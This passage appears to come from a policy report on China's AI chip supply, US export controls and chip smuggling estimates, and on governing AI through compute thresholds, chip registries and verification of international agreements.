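He concludes that China is close to practical self-sufficiency, though with a substantial loss of efficiency. His conclusion is convincing for a single model but not for the whole industry. By his estimate, a K3-scale programme, including experiments, needs 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. Huawei's 950DTs from 2026 would be enough for three to six such programmes, with none left over to serve users.

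### Spare capacity at SMIC

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for. They put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and estimate that with enough high-bandwidth memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

A rough calculation supports them if SMIC's yields are decent. Five million 910Cs need 10 million good dies. That takes about 23,000 wafers a month if 45% of the dies work, but 76,000 if only 14% do. With the 950's smaller dies, the same number of chips would need about 19,000 wafers a month even at the higher defect rate. However, TrendForce, a market research firm, warns that a shortage of capacity at SMIC could hold back Cambricon, so at least one of Huawei's rivals may already be short of dies.

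Even with an unlimited supply of memory, Huawei could make only five million 910Cs, equal to about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. That would still be a large improvement, and more than enough for China to keep a tenth of the world's compute.

SemiAnalysis also underestimated how many chips Huawei could make with slower memory. In 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same, partly because it uses SemiAnalysis's wafer figures. The totals differ mostly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei uses it in half of its chips.

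### What would settle the question

Both groups agree that memory now limits Huawei's Ascend production, so the 2026 output will not show which group is right. The 2027 figures should be more useful because the stockpile will be gone. If SMIC really has spare capacity, Ascend production should rise about as fast as HBM supply. If CXMT reaches the expected 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027 and improves its yields, but Ascend production barely grows, the shortage has moved to processor dies or packaging.

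Epoch AI's range implies that in 2028 Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will produce less than 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei exceeded that share without smuggled memory, it would mean that Epoch AI had underestimated either what China's factories can produce or Huawei's ability to manage with less memory per chip.

Progress in training is harder to forecast. The best test would be for DeepSeek or Moonshot to pretrain its strongest model on Huawei's Ascend chips and publish how long it took. Cunningham estimates that pretraining a K3-sized model on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 33 to 146 days. A result near 33 days would suggest that Huawei's software no longer holds developers back much, while another return to Nvidia chips would suggest that it still does.

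## How export controls limit China's computing power

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly because it can't freely buy the foreign machines and memory that would let it make more. Governments block those sales with export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods or services abroad. The United States began using them against China's AI industry in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced matching rules in 2023. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US rules and decides on licences.

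American rules now restrict a Chinese company's ability to get more computing power, whether it buys chips, orders its own designs from a foreign foundry, uses a factory in China or rents chips abroad.

| Route | What needs a licence | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Fast AI chips for China, or for Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Slower chips, some licensed H200s, smuggled chips |
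| Foreign foundries | AI chips that TSMC or others make for Chinese designers | Orders through front companies |
| Factories in China | Advanced equipment and HBM | Older machines, stockpiles, smuggled HBM |
| Rented computing | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Smaller rentals |

### How the rules measure a chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, a few weeks after the government sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting some of their exports. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), the rules covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and supplies for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. A chip needed a licence only if it had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore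 slowed the links on its two best models and sold the altered versions, the A800 and H800, in China until BIS changed the test in October 2023.

The new test ignores links and starts from total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China after the 2023 export rules. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100.

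H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

Using 8 bits gives almost the same results, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed of both chips. If formats give different results, the highest result counts.

A limit on TPP alone would let a company buy many small, fast chips instead of a few large ones. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. The H100 and H20 both have a die area of 814 mm², which gives the H100 a performance density of 19.4 and the H20 one of 2.9. The thresholds for data-centre chips are as follows.

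| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Needs a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Needs a licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Needs a licence, or advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Needs a licence, or advance notice to BIS |

The H20 is just outside every row. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is below 3.2.

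Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those nearly 1.5 million chips had the arithmetic capacity of only about 220,000 H100s, but each reads its memory about 20% faster than an H100, so by memory speed they equal about 1.75 million H100s. The 2023 thresholds therefore limited training in China much more than inference, which depends more on memory speed. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speeds. The US government relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20.

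Limiting the performance of each chip also does not limit the total computing power China can import. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a list price above $35 billion in total, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chips that are not for data centres need a licence only if their TPP is at least 4,800, or 0.3 of an H100's. If the cards are just under that limit, 3 million of them would supply about 900,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Huawei's output in 2026. The actual total could be much lower, and graphics cards are poorly suited to training large models because they usually lack HBM and fast links between chips.

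### Foundries, machines and memory

Most of the factories that could help China are outside the United States. The United States regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC can't make advanced chips without American machines, so it needs a US licence to make a fast AI chip for a Chinese designer, even though the chip never enters the United States.

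A foundry can't always tell what a die is for or who ordered it, as TSMC discovered when Huawei obtained dies through a front company. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore told foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show it isn't. If BIS has approved the chip's designer, the foundry can accept the designer's word. For chips from other designers, the foundry or packaging company could rebut the presumption by confirming, for example, that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A phone processor has about 20 billion and the B300 has 208 billion. In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of ways to rebut the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

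The equipment rules are meant to stop China from making advanced chips itself. In October 2023 BIS added more types of machine and extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). The rules also bar Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, which matters because the machines need regular maintenance. In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List, its list of restricted buyers, and created two more foreign direct product rules (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). It also restricted HBM, with a threshold low enough to cover every type then in production.

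These rules would have achieved much less without the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and a year later it added two older models that the United States had already tried to control under American law. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023, including machines for cleaning, depositing and etching. The Japanese rules do not name China, but it is not among the 42 friendly countries to which they make exports easier.

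The allied rules came nearly a year after the American ones, and Chinese factories used the time to stockpile equipment. They also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024. Equipment controls also don't remove machines that are already installed, and SMIC still uses those machines to make its most advanced chips.

### The H200 and Beijing's own restrictions

In 2025, after trade talks and a meeting with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes the rule that followed on 15 January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had refused licences for these sales by default. It now reviews each application on its merits if the exporter shows that American customers have enough supply, has an independent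 American laboratory test the chips, and checks who will use them, including remotely.

The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B300 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of at least 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. The chips also have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government can collect a 25% tariff.

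Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but in July the BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By then, most of the delay was on the Chinese side. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies had to tell Beijing how many chips they wanted and why, and that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Chinese officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, saw the H200s as temporary relief for developers, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

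The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In early November, AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

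Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and planned no more shipments (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in sales would cover about 80,000 H200s, far fewer than the 600,000 reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the report's two unnamed sources overestimated the stockpile. If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing was keeping out chips with about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

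### Chips in other countries

For years, Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy at home. At the imaginary Dublin site, for example, a Beijing company could have taken over the German carmaker's rental of 5,000 B300s, and export rules generally would not have prevented it.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended controls on AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)). That left some sellers unsure which older requirements still applied. Whether Chinese companies then acquired Blackwell chips without the necessary licences, through subsidiaries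 in places such as Malaysia, is disputed, according to Quartz (2026). BIS (2026) stated in guidance at the end of May 2026 that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located, and that this had been true since before the Diffusion Rule.

A new rule on rentals, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. In the Dublin example, the owner might now need a licence before installing B300s for a Chinese tenant, depending largely on how BIS interprets "significant".

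The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on. Customers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sales. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia fairly easily, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply for a licence. The rule makes diversion harder but also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

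It is too early to measure the effect on China. Estimates of national computing power are based on where chips are located or who owns them, so nobody has a good figure for how much computing power Chinese companies were renting before the rule took effect.

### Estimating what smugglers bring in

Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in the country at that time. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of it, smuggled chips would provide more than half of China's AI compute.

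The researchers estimated the flow from both ends. On the export side, they listed cases from indictments and press investigations in which chips allegedly left legal supply chains. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which two cases account for nearly nine-tenths. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed much of it on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 more than Nvidia found at its sites. Courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations. In simplified form, the calculation is

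smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Epoch AI's median for the last term is 25%, and its median result on this side is 530,000. That implies it counts a little under half of the alleged chips as having arrived:

282,000 × 0.47 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 530,000

The estimate would be 1.3 million with a detection rate of 10% and about 170,000 with a rate of 80%. Nobody knows the true rate, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

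On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then allowed for buyers who bypass dealers. With 75 dealers, 2,000 chips each and 82% of the trade going through them, the total would be

75 × 2,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 183,000 chips a year

Epoch AI's own estimate for 2024 is 169,000. The dealer method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents over both years. The two results are close, but they are not independent, because both use evidence from some of the same press investigations and may count some of the same chips.

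Earlier estimates by other researchers fall within Epoch AI's range. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. This differs from Epoch AI's estimate mostly because of the mix of chips assumed. Epoch AI thinks roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s.

Malaysia's export records provide a partial check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but $3.2 billion of that is missing from Malaysia's records. Smuggling could explain why China's figure is higher. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer can declare them there, but an exporter in Malaysia has good reason to hide their destination. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of hardware as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or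 more than a quarter of the central estimate. Some of the gap could have other causes. For example, if servers made in Malaysia reach China through Singapore, Malaysia may record Singapore as the destination while China records Malaysia as the origin.

### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from BIS. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text of the annual defence bill, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, includes three measures on chips. The House could vote on it that week. The Senate must also pass it and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

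For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). BIS already refuses such sales, so the act would mainly stop a president from allowing them as a concession in negotiations, as happened with the H200. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American controls on equipment, and the Chip Security Act covers checks on the location of exported chips.

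The bills had been in preparation for months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes their sudden progress to criticism from both parties over whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with export law. Huang had resigned as chief executive in November. China had already called the measures a threat to global supply chains in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

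### How much computing power the controls have cost China

China has about 10% of the world's AI compute by location and 5% by ownership. Supporters of the export controls cite this small share, but it does not prove that the controls caused it, because the EU has an even smaller share although American rules let it buy almost any chip.

Past sales give a rough idea of how many chips China would have bought without restrictions. Before the October 2023 rules, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue in China and the other restricted countries. A fifth of its expected 2026 output would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times what Huawei will make. Washington approved ten buyers for up to 100,000 H200s each, or up to about 1 million in total, and Beijing let in far fewer. By this estimate, American limits account for most of the shortfall and Beijing's restrictions for up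 to about 1 million of it. The estimate assumes that China would have kept buying at the old rate, which is uncertain because its government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

Prices also suggest that chips are scarce in China. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier, and one with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million (AsiaOne). The worldwide shortage and Beijing's import limits caused some of the increase, so the prices can't show how much the American rules contributed.

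The evidence is clearer for equipment and memory, because Beijing wants both and Chinese companies have tried hard to get them. SMIC still has no EUV machines, and Huawei is short of HBM. These controls make it difficult for China to replace the H200s that Beijing turns away. Without them, China might be able to replace much of what it can't import.

### Lost sales, self-supply and retaliation

Critics say the controls make American companies lose their Chinese customers. Huang made this case for years, and in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). He had an obvious commercial interest, and Nvidia's results show little sign of lost sales. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and licensed sales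 to China were only 2% of it. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can find other buyers for nearly everything it can't sell to China. The critics' argument will be stronger if supply catches up with demand, and it is already stronger for equipment makers, which have fewer alternative customers.

Huang's more serious argument is that developers who use Nvidia chips write software for them, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei, so selling good but not leading chips to China would slow the growth of a Chinese rival. The H200 episode was a fair test of this idea, and Beijing refused most of the chips even though Chinese companies wanted them. Critics of the controls can reply that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. They could be right, and if so, loosening the controls now would not undo whatever the controls did to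 speed up China's chip programme.

China has retaliated mostly with controls on minerals. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS published its rules on HBM and equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it also claimed authority over some foreign products that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does for products made with American technology. China suspended that measure after Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, and the United States allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China soon afterwards. Nvidia had also lobbied for months, so it is unclear how much the mineral controls influenced the decision, but they probably made the US government more willing to bargain.

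Such disputes can also affect Europe. In October 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese packaging plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government took control of the company. European carmakers soon ran short of simple, cheap chips.

### Why the effect on models is harder to see

There is good evidence that the controls have reduced China's supply of chips, but much weaker evidence that they have held back Chinese models. In 2026, those models were only months behind the best American ones, partly because methods spread and developers can train on stronger models' answers.

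The effect of losing access to chips builds up slowly. If a country had been keeping pace with a world stock that grows 2.5 times a year and then stopped getting new chips, after one year it would have 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, after two years 16%, and after three about 6%. China was never cut off completely. It could buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and it still has smuggled and domestic chips. Most of the models cited as proof that the controls have failed came from developers who had bought many of their chips legally.

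Chinese developers' behaviour suggests that the shortage matters to them. They have paid three times the earlier price for H200 servers, and the Chinese government made an exception to its own import limits so that they could train models. But this shows only that more chips would help. American developers say the same, although the United States has seven times as much compute as China.

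## How computing power is used to regulate AI

Export controls use hardware to limit what a rival country can develop. A government can also use hardware to monitor and restrict AI development at home, an approach called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for it, which is that chips are easier to regulate than algorithms, data or talent. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or data set, and nobody can measure talent precisely, but chips are physical objects that only one company can use at a time. The paper's authors disagreed about which measures were desirable, and several of them worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

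### Four properties of hardware

One argument for regulating AI through computing power relies on four properties of AI hardware: outsiders can detect it, owners can withhold it, regulators can count it, and few companies supply it. The 2026 evidence is mixed on the first three and strongest on the small number of suppliers.

Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers as having tens of thousands of chips and drawing up to dozens of megawatts, which makes them hard to hide. Newer chips need much less space and power for the same work. The table shows what a 100-day training run requires with B300 chips running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed.

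| Training compute | B300s | Racks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 580 | 8 | about 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York threshold) | 5,800 | 80 | about 8 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 58,000 | 800 | about 80 MW |

Regulators can't rely on detecting AI projects from outside, except for the very largest. Eight racks fit in one room, where no satellite could identify them, and even the 10²⁶-operation training run needs little more than half of the hypothetical Dublin site. Epoch AI's public database of the largest data centres covers only about 27% of the world's AI compute.

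Withholding computing power works well for rented chips, because a cloud company can disconnect a customer. It works less well for chips that have left the legal supply chain, such as those smuggled into China. It also can't stop people from running a model they have already downloaded.

Counting chips is easier than counting the operations used to train a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't always disclose or even track their exact training compute. The usual formula gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meituan's LongCat 2.0, but the inputs are rounded, so an outsider can't tell whether the model is above or below the EU threshold. Whether a cluster exceeds a limit can also depend on the number format used to measure its speed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report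 clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of 15,000 B300s would be below that limit with 8-bit numbers but above it with 4-bit numbers.

The AI chip supply chain is still very concentrated, and the main exception is China's own production. China's output of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 could support some 75 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 100 days if the chips were used for nothing else. Regulators could learn little about those chips from Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records.

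### Which tools are law

Training-compute thresholds are the most developed legal tool. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the systemic-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in that category. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Non-binding guidelines use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help define which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

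Providers must notify the European Commission once they know they are developing a model with systemic risk, and they must assess and reduce its risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn. The Commission says it will try technical discussions with companies first. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

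California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

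| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ threshold | EU law | The Commission's AI Office |
| 10²⁶ threshold in California | State law since January 2026 | Attorney General |
| 10²⁶ threshold in New York | State law from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |
| Customer checks by data-centre operators | Condition of some US export licences | BIS |
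| Location checks on exported chips | Bill before Congress | Commerce Department, if it passes |
| International chip registry | Proposal | Nobody |
| Public allocation of computing time | Existing programmes in the US and EU | The bodies that run them |

Customer checks would let a regulator see who is renting large amounts of compute. BIS has proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their customers (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*). Some export licences already require such checks. Under the January 2026 rule on H200s, for example, the Chinese buyer must screen the people who use its chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the US government has attached similar conditions to individual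 deals in other countries.

Cloud companies already have much of the information because they bill by the chip-hour. A B300 can perform at most 1.8 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations an hour, so a customer who has rented fewer than 5.6 million chip-hours can't have done a training run of 10²⁶ operations at that precision. A larger bill doesn't prove that the customer did such a run, since the chips may have been used to serve users. A developer could also spread its training over several cloud companies, none of which would see the total.

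Under a chip registry, manufacturers would give every AI chip a unique identifier and sellers would report each transfer, so auditors could look for missing chips. Sastry and colleagues think unregistered "ghost chips" would be rare because advanced chip factories are so hard to build. Their argument is weaker if China stays outside the registry.

The Chip Security Act, part of the House's December defence bill, is meant to show whether exported chips are still where they should be. One method it allows is a signal to the chip that the chip must answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

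maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip supposedly in Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is elsewhere, because network congestion can cause delay. The chip also needs a secret key that no other machine can copy, or another machine in Malaysia could reply for it.

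The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing and did not comment. The version that a House committee passed in March also lets the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead of signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive. The objection is sound, and random inspections would address it.

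Governments can also steer AI by deciding who gets time on public computers. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving priority to defensive work, such as cybersecurity, so that defences are ready before dangerous capabilities spread. California's SB 53 created a consortium to plan a public computing resource called CalCompute (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). Such programmes can support useful research, but they don't directly affect companies that have their own chips.

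### Why national totals are not enough

Suppose a country has 58,000 B300s, or 145,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, they perform

58,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 10²⁷ operations

in 100 days. That total is compatible with very different kinds of AI development.

| Use of the country's chips | Training runs | FLOP per run | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
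| One developer trains a frontier model | 1 | 10²⁷ | EU, California, New York |
| Fifty companies train a model each | 50 | 2 × 10²⁵ | EU only |
| Laboratories train small models | 12,500 | 8 × 10²² | None |
| Cloud companies run finished models | 0 | None | None |

A regulator needs to know four things about the chips used to train an AI model: where they are, who owns them, who uses them and how many operations they performed. From the location, the regulator can tell whether the network could support one large training run and where to send inspectors. The owner has the billing records and can cut off a user. The user is usually the company with legal duties as a developer. The regulator needs the total number of operations across every site the developer used to tell whether the model has crossed a compute threshold.

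If the San Francisco developer rented the whole Dublin site, it could complete a 10²⁶ run in 58 days. Neither customs data nor ownership data would show the run. Epoch AI's estimates of chip use are more useful, but they give a developer's total compute, not the amount used for each model.

### Which government can act

The United States can act at nearly every stage because it has authority over Nvidia, the five largest hyperscalers and most leading developers, and most of the world's AI compute is on its territory. So far the federal government has used this authority mainly to decide who can buy chips, while the states have set the legal thresholds for American developers.

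The EU had less than 5% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Its regulatory power comes mainly from its market of 450 million people. A company that trains a model in Texas must follow the AI Act if it wants to sell the model in Europe. Losing that market is a strong threat to OpenAI or Google, but a weak one to a developer with few European customers, and weaker still to a company that keeps its model for internal use. The AI Office also can't recall model parameters that people have already downloaded.

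China's government has authority over its developers and chip factories, and it already requires companies to explain why they want Nvidia H200 chips. It therefore probably knows more about these companies' hardware than any foreign government does. It has less control over chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, where the host country and often the United States have authority. Other governments have few ways to check what happens inside China.

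### What an agreement would require

If the EU, the United States and China wanted to limit large training runs, each would need some assurance that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors first rule out hardware that couldn't support such a run, then check that the remaining hardware isn't being used for one. They would monitor training because nobody yet knows how to recognise dangerous AI development directly.

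*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit the speed of the links between chips, since conventional training needs much more communication between them than inference does. Inspectors could also monitor a site's power use, heat and network traffic, and the draft cites the round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear sites as a precedent. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because a model spends much of that stage of training generating answers, which can look like inference from outside.

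The United States would have to admit inspectors to most of the sites, because it has most of the chips. Its companies would worry about trade secrets, and some sites may be used for classified work. The EU has few large sites to inspect, but ASML's delivery and maintenance records would help show where advanced chip factories operate. Taiwan and South Korea would also need to take part, since TSMC's packaging records and the memory makers' sales are among the best checks on how many AI chips exist.

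China would have to declare its domestic production and the chips that reached it illegally, which may be the hardest part to verify. A 10²⁶-operation run lasting 100 days needs about 14,500 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million. Even if inspectors accounted for 98% of that difference, they could miss up to 26,000 chips, enough for a prohibited run. Raising the limit to 10²⁷ would make violations easier to detect, because a violator would need to hide ten times as many chips, but it would also permit more powerful models.

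### Better methods and fixed thresholds

Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every six to eight months, a developer could match a model trained with that much compute in October 2023 using only 1.2 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026, which is below the EU's lower threshold. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

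Thresholds also come to cover too many models as more companies can afford large training runs. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but it was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the official text of July 2026.

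Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will keep requiring the most compute, even as older capabilities come to need less. This is a good answer if regulators mainly want to watch the frontier, and a threshold that rises over time would suit that purpose. The answer doesn't help with a dangerous capability that needs less compute every year, and raising the threshold would make that problem worse.

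Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Biden's order therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Changes after training can take even less compute. Researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Compute thresholds can help regulators decide which large models to examine first, but they can't replace tests of what a model does.

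### Computation after training

A model can also get better results by using more compute for each answer, for example by producing many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares laws that set compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference, the stage when a trained model produces answers. It argues that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ FLOP of training in a model that uses more compute per answer.

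*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining both kinds of compute in one measure:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the weights a and b on training and inference compute were equal, a hundredfold increase in inference compute would make up for a hundredfold reduction in training compute. The actual weights would differ from task to task, so regulators would have trouble applying any fixed pair. Developers also don't know at release how much compute users will spend on an answer.

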